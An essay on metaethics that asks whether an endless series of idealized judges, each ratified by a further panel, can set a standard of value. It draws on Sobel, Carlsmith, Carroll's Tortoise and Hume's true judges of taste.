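# The regress of ratification: can an endless panel of idealized judges set a standard of value?

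## Defining value by what idealized judges would say

Metaethics is the study of what judgements of value are about and what, if anything, makes them true. According to one family of answers, a thing is valuable because people would endorse it if they were better informed, clearer-headed or more impartial. We will call this the idealizing view, and the judge or judges whose verdict would settle the matter a panel. A panel may be one person, many copies of one person, or a group. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces one line of the view to John Stuart Mill. Mill held that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for the person's well-being. Sobel finds later versions in Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton, among others.

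To call a judge "idealized", we have to decide which changes to a judge count as improvements. If that decision is itself a judgement of value, then on the idealizing view it is right only because a suitable panel would endorse it, and that panel's suitability would need endorsement from a further panel. Ratification is approval by a further panel, and a series in which every ratifying panel needs ratification of its own is a ratification regress. Can such a series set a standard of value? If not, where may it stop, and what would justify stopping there?

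### Why anyone would idealize

Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, found it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. Williams's rule was that a desire gives a person no reason to act if the desire rests on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would serve it. He was writing about reasons for action, but the case extends easily to value. Drinking from the bottle is not good for the man, because he would not want to do it if he knew what was in it.

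That answer needs no fact about value beyond the man and his wishes, which is much of its appeal. A theory that equates what is good for people with whatever they now want makes the petrol good for him. Realists about value can easily allow for error, since they hold that there are facts about value that people can miss, but they then have to explain what sort of facts these are and how anyone comes to know them. Anti-realists, as the term is used here, deny that there are facts about value independent of what any actual or hypothetical judge would endorse, but they would still like people to be able to get value wrong. Idealization makes this possible because what a person wants can differ from what the panel would endorse. People can want what is bad for them or fail to want what is good for them. In two of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart,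 with whom she would be miserable, and a man has no wish for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

The petrol case is easy because the man's aim stays the same. He wants gin, and the extra information only corrects his view of how to get it. Williams also allowed deliberation to change what a person wants. Someone who imagines more concretely what a hoped-for change would be like may lose the desire for it, and imagination can also create new desires. Most of the difficulty arises once the process can alter what a person wants for its own sake, because there is then no fixed aim to check the process against.

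### What the word "because" commits the view to

On the idealizing view, an outcome is valuable for a person if, and because, that person's panel would endorse it. A realist could accept this claim without the "because". If value existed independently of the judges and good judges never missed it, endorsement and value would always go together, but the endorsement wouldn't make anything valuable. In Sobel's phrase, the relevant desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for a person. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Idealizers choose the second option, with a panel in place of the gods and value in place of piety.

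People ordinarily pick good judges by checking their record against answers the judges did not produce. An airline compares its forecaster's predictions with the weather, and a hospital compares a radiologist's readings with biopsies. If the panel's verdict makes a thing valuable, there is no independent answer against which to check candidates for the panel. The philosopher David Enoch built a challenge to idealizing views on this point, and Sobel's article is an attempt to answer it. A panel of sober people and a panel of hypnotized people would each be right by its own verdicts, so anyone who prefers the sober panel needs a reason other than that its members get value right more often.

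Panels can still be accurate or inaccurate about ordinary facts, such as what a bottle holds, how pineapple tastes, or what ten years of a certain marriage would be like. Sobel rests his defence on this. He argues that a desire formed in ignorance is a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it, and that an informed desire is more truly a desire for the option itself. This is a good reply as far as it goes, and it handles the case of someone who wants to drink from a bottle without knowing it holds petrol. But it doesn't fully justify using a panel as the standard. Two judges could know all the same facts and still want different things, because one of them is more tender-hearted or learned the facts in a different order. Their factual accuracy gives us no reason to prefer one judge to the other, or to require that judges also be calm, impartial, or consistent.

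### When an endless series does harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to or generates the next. Maurin's *Infinite Regress* (2007) distinguishes two ingredients of a regress, a general rule that applies again to its own results and a statement that triggers the rule. For ratification, the rule would be "every suitable panel is suitable because a further suitable panel would endorse it", and the statement would be "some panel is suitable".

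The rule is an addition to the idealizing view. Someone could hold that value depends on panels but that a panel's suitability depends on something else. No regress would then begin, though that person would have to explain what that is. The word "further" in the rule prevents self-ratification, in which the series loops and the judges a procedure produces approve that same procedure.

An endless series need not be a fault. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on forever. Hardly anyone objects to this series. The snow makes the first sentence true, and each later truth depends on the one before it, never on one further along. The series of counting numbers is also endless, and just as harmless.

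The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a comparable story about borrowed sugar. Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. If the chain were finite, the sugar would have come from the last lender, who would now be a bag short. In the endless chain, Anne gains a bag without anyone losing one. Each borrower has sugar only because the next one had it, and nothing explains how any sugar got into the chain.

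A vicious regress, for present purposes, is an endless series that prevents the theory that generates it from serving its purpose. Maurin argues that the only interesting source of viciousness is the direction of dependence between the levels. A theory that contradicts itself is flawed whether or not anyone derives a regress from it, and infinite length can't be the fault, since the harmless series are infinite too. Nolan, in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, disagrees. He argues that regresses can be vicious for several sorts of reasons, and that some are bad only because they posit more things than the theory is worth. The dispute makes little difference for panels of idealized judges, because the panels are hypothetical and a charge of extravagance therefore seems weak. Idealizers should worry more that each panel's standing depends on the next panel.

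Whether a regress is a problem depends largely on what it is supposed to explain. In an example reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each either active or passive, where an object becomes active only if the next one makes it so. The objects could consistently be all active or all passive. If they are all active, each is active because of the next, but nothing in the row explains why they are all active rather than all passive. Ricki Bliss, discussing chains of things that depend on other things for their existence, concludes that such a regress is benign if we want to explain each member, but vicious if we want to explain why there are any such things at all.

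A theory of what makes things valuable aims to give the larger explanation. Panels are also in a worse position than Priest's objects, because there might be one endless series of panels, each approved by the next, that ranks honesty above happiness, and another equally orderly series that ranks happiness above honesty. Every approval in either series has a local explanation, but none of these explains why one series should be the standard rather than the other.

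Peter Klein's defense of endless chains of reasons for belief might show how each panel could avoid borrowing its authority from the next. One belief supports another, he suggests, by making it more probable. The supporting belief must have reasons of its own, but having them is not part of why it supports anything, so nothing passes down the chain. An idealizer who wants to copy Klein has to name a feature of the approving panel, other than its own approval by the next, that makes its approval count. Mere approval can't be that feature, because then hypnotized judges would do as well as any others. But a feature that could make approval count also looks good enough to stop at. It would count without further ratification, so the endless series behind it would be unnecessary.

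The traditional choice in ethics is to stop the regress. Aristotle argued that if everything good were good only for the sake of some other good thing, all desire would be futile, and he concluded that there must be a highest good that people want for itself. The main alternative is a circle or web of support. Laurence BonJour's theory of knowledge shows how a web can be more than a simple circle. In his theory, a whole system of beliefs is justified because it is coherent, and each belief is justified only by belonging to the system. Someone who defines value by the verdicts of idealized judges could try the same approach with panels and verdicts that support one another, though rival systems might be equally coherent.

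### Making right and finding out

Suppose a patient asks a doctor about a suspicious mole, then asks a second doctor to check the diagnosis, then a third to check the second's work. The checking may go on forever without producing certainty, but that limits only what the patient can find out, not whether the mole is malignant.

The ratification regress is more serious for an idealizer, because the panels are meant to make the verdict right. If the series of panels settles nothing, there is no right answer, not even an unknown one. Moral philosophers face both kinds of regress, one when they try to justify a moral belief and the other when they explain why a thing is good by pointing to something else that is good. An argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

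The confusion can also favour the critic unfairly. Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want. That may be true, but it would not follow that such a person would want nothing in particular. The view would still stand as a definition of value, even if it were useless as a guide.

### Three tests for a procedure

To pass the test of existence, a procedure must yield a verdict, and it can fail by requiring a judge who could not exist. In an earlier article, Sobel doubted that anyone could accurately forecast all the first kisses open to them, because after a few kisses a person can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody would. If a qualified judge must know what it is like to experience every option, in every condition in which one might meet it, there may be no qualified judge. An endless series of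 panels may also fail the test, because it has no last panel to announce a result. It could still pass if the verdicts changed less and less from level to level and approached one answer.

The procedure may also yield more than one verdict. Sobel describes a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organizers cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order, because one taste affects the next. They can correct for order because they are trying to find out a fact about how each flavour tastes to this person. A panel judging whole ways of life must also experience them in some order, and different orders might produce judges who love different things. There would then be several answers to what the idealized judge would say, and choosing one would require a further judgement of value. This failure can be partial. If the judges produced by every version of the procedure condemn torture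 but disagree about opera, the procedure still yields a single verdict on torture.

The test of a verdict's authority is whether it has a claim on the person it would bind. In an example Williams takes from Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Even if a panel of those ancestors delivered a single verdict, Owen could still ask what it has to do with him. Sobel points out that the connection need not depend on what a person wants at the moment. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would like it is hardly alienated from it. It is much less clear how far this point extends from trying a new flavour to acquiring a new character.

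An account can easily pass some of these tests by failing another. Anyone can get a single verdict by naming a panel and refusing further questions, but Owen would object to that refusal. A panel assembled faithfully from a person's own conflicting wants has a much better claim on that person, but it may well give several answers.

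## The copies who must approve every step

Anyone who wants to name a suitable panel has to say how to turn an ordinary, muddled person into an idealized one. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, goes through the possible ways of doing so and concludes that none of them yields a single panel with a good claim to be the standard. He writes as a sympathizer, since the idealizing view had been his own best guess about the nature of value. He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

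1. What is valuable for a person depends on what that person would value after suitable idealization.
2. Different ways of idealizing the same person produce judges who value different things.
3. The view therefore needs something that makes some ways of idealizing suitable and others not.
4. Three things might do this: the world, meaning facts that owe nothing to the person's attitudes; the person's actual attitudes; or the person's idealized attitudes.
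5. The world does not single out one way of idealizing.
6. Actual attitudes conflict about how to idealize, and a theory that relies on them leaves no room for error in them.
7. Idealized attitudes bring back the question of how to idealize, so the answer goes round in a circle or on without end.
8. Unless the different ways happen to agree, then, idealization supplies no privileged standard of value.

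Premise 2 wouldn't hold for every creature. Carlsmith imagines a robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. Engineers could make Clippy far cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to see that the goal was still there. But if they can read the goal in the slot, they don't need an idealized Clippy to learn what is valuable for Clippy. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, though he allows that someone might dispute this. People's beliefs, wants and habits of thought form a tangle, and idealizers want a process that turns it into coherent values. They can't require the process to leave those values unchanged, because on their view the values are whatever the process produces.

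Some processes that produce coherent judges are plainly unsuitable. Blows to the head or brainwashing might turn a person into someone who consistently wants to eat as many bricks as possible. A more troubling case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist who doesn't usually avoid books learns that it would convert her too. Her panel will consist of egoists if the suitable way of idealizing her includes reading the novel, and may well consist of altruists if it doesn't. Before reading the novel, she might call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. No fact about value outside her attitudes can settle which description is correct.

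We might distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever the message. That test rules out an orator who can talk anyone into anything, but not the novel, which converts people because of what is in it. It also rules out some innocent influences, such as the process by which people grow attached to their home town and family, since it would have attached them just as firmly to a different town and family.

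### Can the facts pick the panel?

Full information seems the best candidate for a way of idealizing that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. No human brain could hold all that information, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows ordinary Joe his ideal world, full of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The machines compute something Joe lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe says warily that it is a bit like happiness, but when Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

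Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, just as the altruist would agree with the egoists if she read the novel. He wants to know whether his agreement would be insight or corruption, and he can't tell from the fact that he would agree.

Information clearly prevents mistakes about means, such as taking petrol for gin, but idealizers want more than that. Carlsmith lists eight people who seem to be wrong about what to value, and only one of them, a man devoted to a mindless robot that he takes for a puppy, is straightforwardly making that kind of mistake. Another, Giovanni, believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, but he could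 know everything about suits, children and charities and still not know which one.

A better argument for full information is that if there are no independent facts about value, a fully informed person has nothing left to discover. Carlsmith finds this appealing, but full information still leaves galaxy Joe with most of his choices to make. According to a line of thought that goes back to David Hume, people can't work out what to want for its own sake from knowledge of the world alone. An anti-realist who accepts this about ordinary knowledge has no reason to think complete knowledge is different. And since the order in which they learn things can matter, fully informed galaxy Joes might want different worlds.

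It also matters how different an idealized judge is from the individual whose values are in question. With enough changes, a dog could become a being with a galaxy-sized brain. Yet hardly anyone deciding whether to put down a dog called Fido would feel bound to consider what Fido would say after those changes. Carlsmith admits that this objection is imprecise, but it suggests that even a single, fully informed verdict might have little authority over the creature it was about.

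Idealizers can narrow the field by requiring more than information, such as vivid imagination, empathy, calm, or a certain balance between general principles and intuitions about cases. They can also ask for a crowd of copies who argue, bet and vote. Each addition needs a reason, including why people should decide when they are calm rather than when they are emotional. In discussion with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, Carlsmith considered borrowing the standards of reasoning that work in subjects with right answers, such as physics and mathematics. Physicists may do well to prefer simple theories if the truth in physics is often simple. But if there is no independent truth about value, this gives us no reason to prefer simple theories of value.

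### Can the person pick it?

An idealizer could reply that the altruist's panel should be calm and empathetic because she herself trusts such judges. Her panel would then have an obvious connection with her, which galaxy Joe's verdict on the puppies seems to lack. But people can be as confused about how to make up their minds as about anything else. Part of her may want to read the novel with an open mind, and another part may want to protect her altruism. We can't ask a suitably idealized version of her to decide, because she is unsure what counts as suitable. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on the best voting procedure to use the best procedure to choose one.

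Some people may already be working out their values by a method of their own, which idealization would only have to carry through. Carlsmith doubts that most people have so definite a plan. He imagines a man, Bob, whose method for settling his values depends on the weather, what he had for breakfast or the order in which he read certain books. If we ask Bob which of these methods best represents his real plan, his answer may depend on the same things.

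It is also unclear why people's views about procedure should overrule their other attitudes. Harriet, another of the eight, has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Idealizers usually keep the wish and remove the desire, although Harriet has both. Carlsmith thinks this difficulty may be minor.

The possibility of error is a greater difficulty. If a person's actual attitudes determine the right procedure, she can't be wrong about it. Yet she may discover that her favourite method of reflection would destroy something she cherishes, and reasonably count that against the method. Other people's methods can seem mistaken too. They might settle their beliefs early and stop learning, or happily stare at a whirling pattern of pixels that scrambles their values. We want to tell them that they wouldn't choose such a method if they were better judges, but that appeals to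 their idealized attitudes.

### Ten copies and a thousand years

Suppose the right way to idealize people is the way they would choose after suitable idealization. We still have to say which idealizations are suitable, which is the problem we started with. Carlsmith objects that self-ratification, on which a process is suitable if the person it produces approves of it, is "too cheap". Someone who brainwashes Joe into caring only about paperclips can probably do it so that Joe afterwards regards the brainwashing as enlightenment. The new Joe has a reason to approve, because the process led him to pursue what he now thinks matters. Many kinds of brainwashing could pass this test, whatever values they instilled, because it doesn't require those values to have any connection to what Joe cared about before.

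Having others approve each step of reasoning seems to offer better protection. Carlsmith considers a definition on which a thing is valuable for a person if ten copies of that person would want it after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may take only those steps of reasoning that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about the step for a thousand years. The definition includes no further panel to check the reasoning of those other copies.

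He asks why there aren't a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more levels of checking, and he compares the exercise to a game of naming the largest number. We preferred ten copies to one person because more thought might expose an error, and for the same reason we should prefer a hundred to ten. The numbers grow fast if we add levels. If each panel takes a hundred steps and every step needs its own panel of ten, the original ten copies need a thousand checkers. Those checkers need a hundred thousand more, who need ten million.

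Carlsmith says that practical limits aren't the problem, and that he wants more than advisers who are better than he is. Ten copies might do very well as advisers, but here their verdict is meant to make things valuable.

A defender could consistently insist that the verdict of the ten copies is the standard, so a hundred copies who disagree with them haven't found a mistake. But Joe had a reason to care about the ten copies because they had thought longer and checked more than he had, and by that measure the hundred have a better claim on him. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, since more thought may carry the copies further from the Joe who started and closer to galaxy Joe. Whoever sets the limit has to weigh the risk of error against the risk of estrangement, which is another value judgement.

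### Must approval come first?

The essay describes the checking in two ways. In one, Carlsmith pictures an army of ghostly Joes "who can never move until all the supervisors arrive", and there is always room for more supervisors. Here, approval has to come before a step. His definition, however, depends only on what further copies would endorse if they thought about a step, so no copy has to wait for another.

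If a panel must approve each step before a copy takes it, no copy can ever take a step. The panel has to reason to approve the step, and another panel must approve that reasoning before it starts. Each review takes a thousand years and has to wait for another to finish, so none can be the first.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a similar problem in logic. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept that two sides of a triangle are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that the two sides are equal to the same thing. But it won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down a further premise, that if those two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. It grants this premise at once, then points out that a reader might accept all three statements and still not accept the conclusion.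 So Achilles has to add another premise, that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true. Months later he has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise, which has granted every premise without drawing the conclusion, tells him that there are several million to come.

Besson (2019), in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, remarks that the regress has as many interpretations as interpreters. Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, takes it to show that we need to distinguish premises from rules of inference. If every rule has to go on the list as another premise, the list never ends, so at some point a reasoner has to use a rule. Weatherson adds that we can't learn much from Carroll's paper about which rules there must be. The regress similarly shows that someone in Joe's army of copies has to reason without permission, but not who may do so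 or how, which Joe needed to know.

We could try replacing the supervisors with something less formal, such as the copy's own sense that a step is sound. Philosophers of logic have tried similar repairs. Some require reasoners to believe that their premises support their conclusion, and others require only that they take this to be so in some way that falls short of belief. *Reasoning without regress* (2019) examines recent proposals of both kinds and finds them all inadequate.

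Faster reviews would not solve the problem either. At the start of Carroll's story, Achilles has just finished a race of infinitely many distances, which he says was possible because the distances kept shrinking. Similarly, if each supervising panel took half as long as the panel below it, an endless series of reviews would fit into a finite time. But every review would come after another, so there would be no first review, and the reviewing would be as hard to account for as Anne's bag of sugar.

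If approval need not come before a step is taken, we don't need anything so strange. Each step then has to be one that a further panel would approve, each step in that panel's reasoning has to be one that another panel would approve, and so on. An endless hierarchy of panels can meet this demand.

### Four procedures

To see how much the weaker demand achieves, suppose there are only four procedures for producing judges, and each is reviewed by one of the four, possibly itself. A procedure approves something if the judges it produces would approve it. A procedure qualifies if its reviewer approves it and the reviewer also qualifies.

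Under procedure P, the altruist does not read the novel, and P's altruistic judges approve of P. Under procedure Q, she reads it, and Q's egoistic judges approve of Q. Under procedure S, she stares at the whirling pixels, and P's judges review S and reject it. Under procedure R, she listens to the orator who can talk anyone into anything, and S's judges review R and approve it.

| Procedure | Reviewer | Reviewer's verdict | Qualifies if we build up from nothing? | Qualifies if we strike out only failures? |
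|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (no novel) | P | approves | no | yes |
| Q (novel) | Q | approves | no | yes |
| R (orator) | S | approves | no | no |
| S (pixels) | P | rejects | no | no |

We can start with an empty list and add a procedure only when its reviewer approves it and is already on the list. We can't add P, because its reviewer is P, which isn't on the list yet. Q stays off for the same reason. We can't add R until we've added S, and we can never add S because P rejects it, so the list stays empty.

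Alternatively, we can start with all four procedures on the list and strike one out only when it fails a check. We strike out S because P rejects it. R's reviewer, S, approves it, but S is no longer on the list, so we strike out R too. P and Q stay because each is approved by a reviewer that is still on the list, namely itself.

In symbols, let F(X) be the set of procedures whose reviewers approve them and belong to the set X. A fixed point is a set for which F(X) = X, so that another round of checking leaves it unchanged. If we start from nothing, F(∅) = ∅. If we start from everything:

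F({P, Q, R, S}) = {P, Q, R}

F({P, Q, R}) = {P, Q}

F({P, Q}) = {P, Q}

The empty set is the least fixed point, because every fixed point contains it, and {P, Q} is the greatest, because it contains every fixed point. The other two, {P} and {Q}, lie between them. All four sets fit the definition of "qualifies", so the definition doesn't determine which is the right list. The row of active or passive objects that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Priest also has a least fixed point, where no objects are active, and a greatest, where all of them are.

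If approval has to come first, we start with an empty list and add a step only after a panel already on the list has approved it, so nothing is ever added. If a step need only be one that a further panel would approve, we can start with every step on the list and remove only those that fail. An endless hierarchy in which every panel approves the one below would then stay on the list, although it could never have been added under the first rule.

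The weaker demand excludes both R and S. But it excludes S only because P happens to be the reviewer. If S reviewed itself, its pixel-obsessed judges would presumably approve, and both S and R would pass. The demand also doesn't provide a way to choose between P and Q, which was the altruist's original question.

Requiring every surviving procedure to approve every other doesn't help. Suppose P's altruists reject Q and Q's egoists reject P. A list with both procedures now fails, but a list with only P or only Q passes.

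The altruist could break the tie by putting P on the list at the start, without review, and admitting whatever P approves. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano hoped for idealization in small steps, with the self at each step ratifying the next. This in effect puts the person's present self on the list first. Carlsmith ends by appealing to choices that create a standard instead of conforming to one.

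### Hoping for agreement, or doing without it

None of this would matter much if P and Q led to the same values. Carlsmith considers the hope that beyond some point, more copies, years or levels of checking would not change the conclusion, so the checking could stop anywhere after that. We would still have to know which procedure to continue indefinitely, unless a wide range of procedures ended up in roughly the same place. Whether ever larger panels converge depends on how each level affects the next, and mathematical models can make that precise.

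If an idealizer relies on convergence, whether a standard exists depends on facts about human psychology that nobody has established. In the comments on his essay, Carlsmith guessed that individual deliberation would be fairly sensitive to where it starts. Convergence could also happen for the wrong reason, if some idea were so infectious that every version of Joe adopted it on the way to full information. All the galaxy Joes would then agree, and someone who defines value by their agreement couldn't call the idea a corruption.

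A person might still bet on convergence, reasoning that deferring to the procedures helps if they converge and does no harm if they don't, since every outcome is then as good as any other. One reader of the essay objected that this is a poor bet for people who already have firm convictions. If the altruist defers and the procedures don't converge, she may give up an altruism she thinks worth fighting for and get a more or less arbitrary result.

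The other fallback is to tolerate indeterminacy. Many useful words have vague boundaries. There are bald people, for example, even though nobody can say exactly who counts as bald. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing the amount of helium, however much they disagreed about galaxy Joe's machines. Similarly, people can be unsure which voting system to use and still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses horribly. An idealizer who takes this approach could treat a question as settled when all or nearly all the qualifying panels give the same answer, and accept that other questions have no answer.

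Tolerance needs much less agreement than convergence does, and it is probably the more sensible of the two answers. But it leaves the standard incomplete. The altruist gets no answer about whether to become an egoist, nor does Joe about the puppies, and these were the questions they wanted a panel to settle.

It may give up more than that. The consensus against brick-eating holds among what Carlsmith calls his "remotely plausible" idealized selves, and we need some standard for which selves are plausible. Suppose we add to P and Q a procedure B, which turns people into contented brick-eaters who approve of B. B passes every check, and the panels no longer agree about bricks. To restore the consensus, an idealizer has to exclude B for some other reason, perhaps that its judges have too little in common with the person they started from. That is a good reason, but it comes from outside the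 series of ratifications and serves as a stopping point.

### A stand-in for a better theory

In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about metaethics online, asked whether the idealizing view might be only an "interim meta-ethics", a placeholder until people work out what morality really is. He compared it to the claim that what people should believe about mathematics is whatever idealized versions of themselves would believe. Nobody finds that attractive as a philosophy of mathematics now that there are more direct alternatives, but it might have served well enough when people were much more confused.

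Panels would then only help people find out what is valuable, as the doctors do with the mole, and the answer would be settled wherever the checking stopped. But this means giving up the idealizing view's claim that things are valuable because idealized judges approve of them.

Carlsmith replied that he used to think of the view in much this way. If there are independent facts about value and idealized people always come to recognize them, following one's idealized self leads to the truth. If there are such facts but idealized people can miss them, doing so is still the best anyone can do. If the idealizing view is correct, one's idealized self is right by definition. A person who follows it therefore doesn't go far wrong on any of the three theories.

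He had since come to think this was too easy. A similar argument would support adopting either kind of realism as the interim view. He also found that he couldn't stay neutral about the nature of value, because his opinions about it affected his thinking about particular moral questions at so many points. And the advice to follow one's idealization procedure assumes that there is a definite procedure, which his essay had questioned.

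Wei Dai remained agnostic. He thought an unanswered question was only weak evidence against a theory, because people may not be clever enough to have found the answer yet. He was defending realism about value, but an idealizer could say the same about the missing way to idealize. Using the view as a stand-in wouldn't solve the altruist's problem, since she would still have to decide whether to consult judges who had read the novel. A realist can at least tell her that the question has an answer, because one group of judges may come closer to the truth about value than the other.

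## Hume's true judges and Smith's higher courts

Without independent facts about value, the altruist can't prefer one group of judges for being closer to the truth. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), faced a similar difficulty about art. He held that beauty is a feeling that objects produce in people, which seems to make every reader's taste as good as any other's. Yet he thought that anyone who ranked the poet John Ogilby with Milton was as plainly wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. His solution was to make the joint verdict of a panel of critics the standard of taste.

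### Five qualities and a key

Hume's true judges could be real people, though he thought them rare. A true judge needs good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose, and delicacy to notice small beauties and blemishes. The judge needs practice, which comes from long acquaintance with an art and from going over the same work more than once. The judge must also have compared works of many kinds and degrees of merit, and must be free of prejudice, which includes setting aside any friendship or quarrel with the author.

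Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen are asked to judge a barrel of wine. Both think it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom.

The key proves that both men noticed something real, but not that the wine was good or that a trace of iron makes wine worse. Neither man tasted both the iron and the leather, which suggests one reason for wanting a joint verdict, though Hume doesn't draw that conclusion. He points out that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel. They would only have found it harder to convince the people laughing at them.

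### Is the definition circular?

If a magazine chooses the best films by asking the best reviewers, and chooses the reviewers by checking whether they like the best films, it can defend almost any list. Commentators have accused Hume of the same circular reasoning since at least 1938. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (Kivy, 1967) sets out the circle in three steps: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works.

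Hume saw some of the danger, since he asked how anyone could tell true judges from pretenders. He answered that this is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. He is entitled to that answer only if we can recognize the five qualities of a true judge in someone without first deciding which art is good. Kivy replies to the charge of circularity by checking the qualities one at a time.

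Good sense passes easily, because people show it, or fail to, in many matters that have nothing to do with art. Freedom from prejudice also passes, since someone who can set personal interests aside in a moral dispute can probably do so when judging a poem.

Delicacy is harder to identify without circularity, because in the essay on taste it seems to be the ability to detect what is beautiful. Kivy therefore turns to an essay of 1741 in which Hume connected delicate taste with delicate passions. If the two tend to go together, we could pick out delicate critics by how they respond emotionally to events in their own lives. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, doubts this because Hume recommended cultivating taste to make up for the sorrows of having delicate passions, which suggests that a person can have those passions without the taste. The two also seem to be different abilities, since someone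 who weeps at every misfortune may still not notice that a singer is flat.

Kivy concedes that we cannot tell who has practice and comparison without first knowing what is beautiful or excellent, because Hume describes practice as the frequent contemplation of a kind of beauty and comparison as the weighing of degrees of excellence. This concession seems unnecessary. Windsor points out that critics have to rank bad works as well as good ones, so they need experience of both. We can find out how many operas a critic has heard, and how varied they were, without deciding which were good.

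On this reading, delicacy is the only one of the five qualities that still depends on a judgement of taste. If we need a panel of delicate critics to tell us who is delicate, we need a second panel to tell us who belongs on the first.

### Homer's readers as a panel

Windsor thinks Hume had a better way out than the one Kivy found for him. Some works have pleased people in many countries over many centuries, as Homer did in Athens and Rome and, two thousand years later, in Paris and London. From such works we can draw rough rules about which features please and which displease, and these rules can confirm a judgment of taste as the key confirmed the kinsmen's verdict.

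Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's outstretched hand is too large for its distance from the viewer. The other accepts the rule about proportion but hadn't noticed the hand, and so has some reason to concede that the first has more delicate taste. One case is weak evidence, and the rule has exceptions, since an oversized hand may be no fault in a cubist painting. But many such cases would be good evidence of whose taste is more delicate, and collecting it wouldn't require a true judge.

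This breaks the circle, but it also hands the question to a further panel, everyone who has ever read Homer or looked at an old painting, most of whom have no special training. Hume trusted this panel because biases fade over time. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, and envy can hold back the applause a good one deserves, but the work's effect on human nature remains. He compares beauty with colour. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true colour, even if colour exists only in the senses. Similarly, if people whose faculties are in good order largely agree in their feelings, their agreement gives us the idea of beauty.

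Hume therefore stops the regress by supposing that human beings are made alike enough to enjoy the same things when nothing interferes. The evidence for this is mixed. Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth, when, as Windsor notes, the critic Roberto Longhi did much to revive his reputation. This may suggest that works survive because critics promote them. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, provided it becomes general and lasts. But this test gives different results at different dates, and Hume doesn't say how many centuries are enough. He thought Joseph Addison as obviously superior to John Bunyan as the ocean is to a pond, and few readers would agree now.

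### Why these five qualities?

Kivy found a further problem, which he called an infinite regress. If two readers disagree about a poem and one cites a favourable critic, the other can reply that the critic lacks good sense. Kivy argued that "good sense" praises a person as well as describing one, so Hume has only moved the value judgement from the poem to the critic. If we try to replace "good sense" with plain facts about the critic, our replacement will probably also contain a value judgement, which we would have to replace in turn.

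Windsor rejects the charge in this form, because we can check people's reasoning against the facts whether or not we admire it. But he thinks a deeper problem remains. Even if we can identify people who have all five qualities, we still need a reason to think those qualities make someone a good judge of art. Hume's answer is that all mankind agrees in valuing them. Windsor suggests some exceptions. People may appreciate certain kinds of dance music best when drunk, and the art critic Clement Greenberg avoided practising with a painting before giving his verdict. Another philosopher, Víctor Durà-Vilà, argues that critics sometimes also need courage to champion works that others look down on.

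Mankind is now the panel that approves the critics' qualifications, which works only while mankind is nearly unanimous. If a serious minority prefers drunken judges of dance music, Hume needs a reason to discount that minority that isn't just another opinion about taste. Windsor proposes replacing the single standard with a separate one for each artistic culture, along with its own list of qualifications. This probably describes criticism better than Hume's essay does. But if a culture's shared taste determines both which works are good and who is fit to judge them, an outsider who thinks the whole culture has bad taste has no further standard to appeal to.

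### Ovid at twenty, Tacitus at fifty

Hume never expected true judges to agree about everything. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. One good critic cares most about correctness, while another will forgive twenty faults for one splendid line. Hume says people choose favourite authors as they choose friends. He thinks "we seek in vain for a standard" when a difference comes from temperament or age and neither side is to blame.

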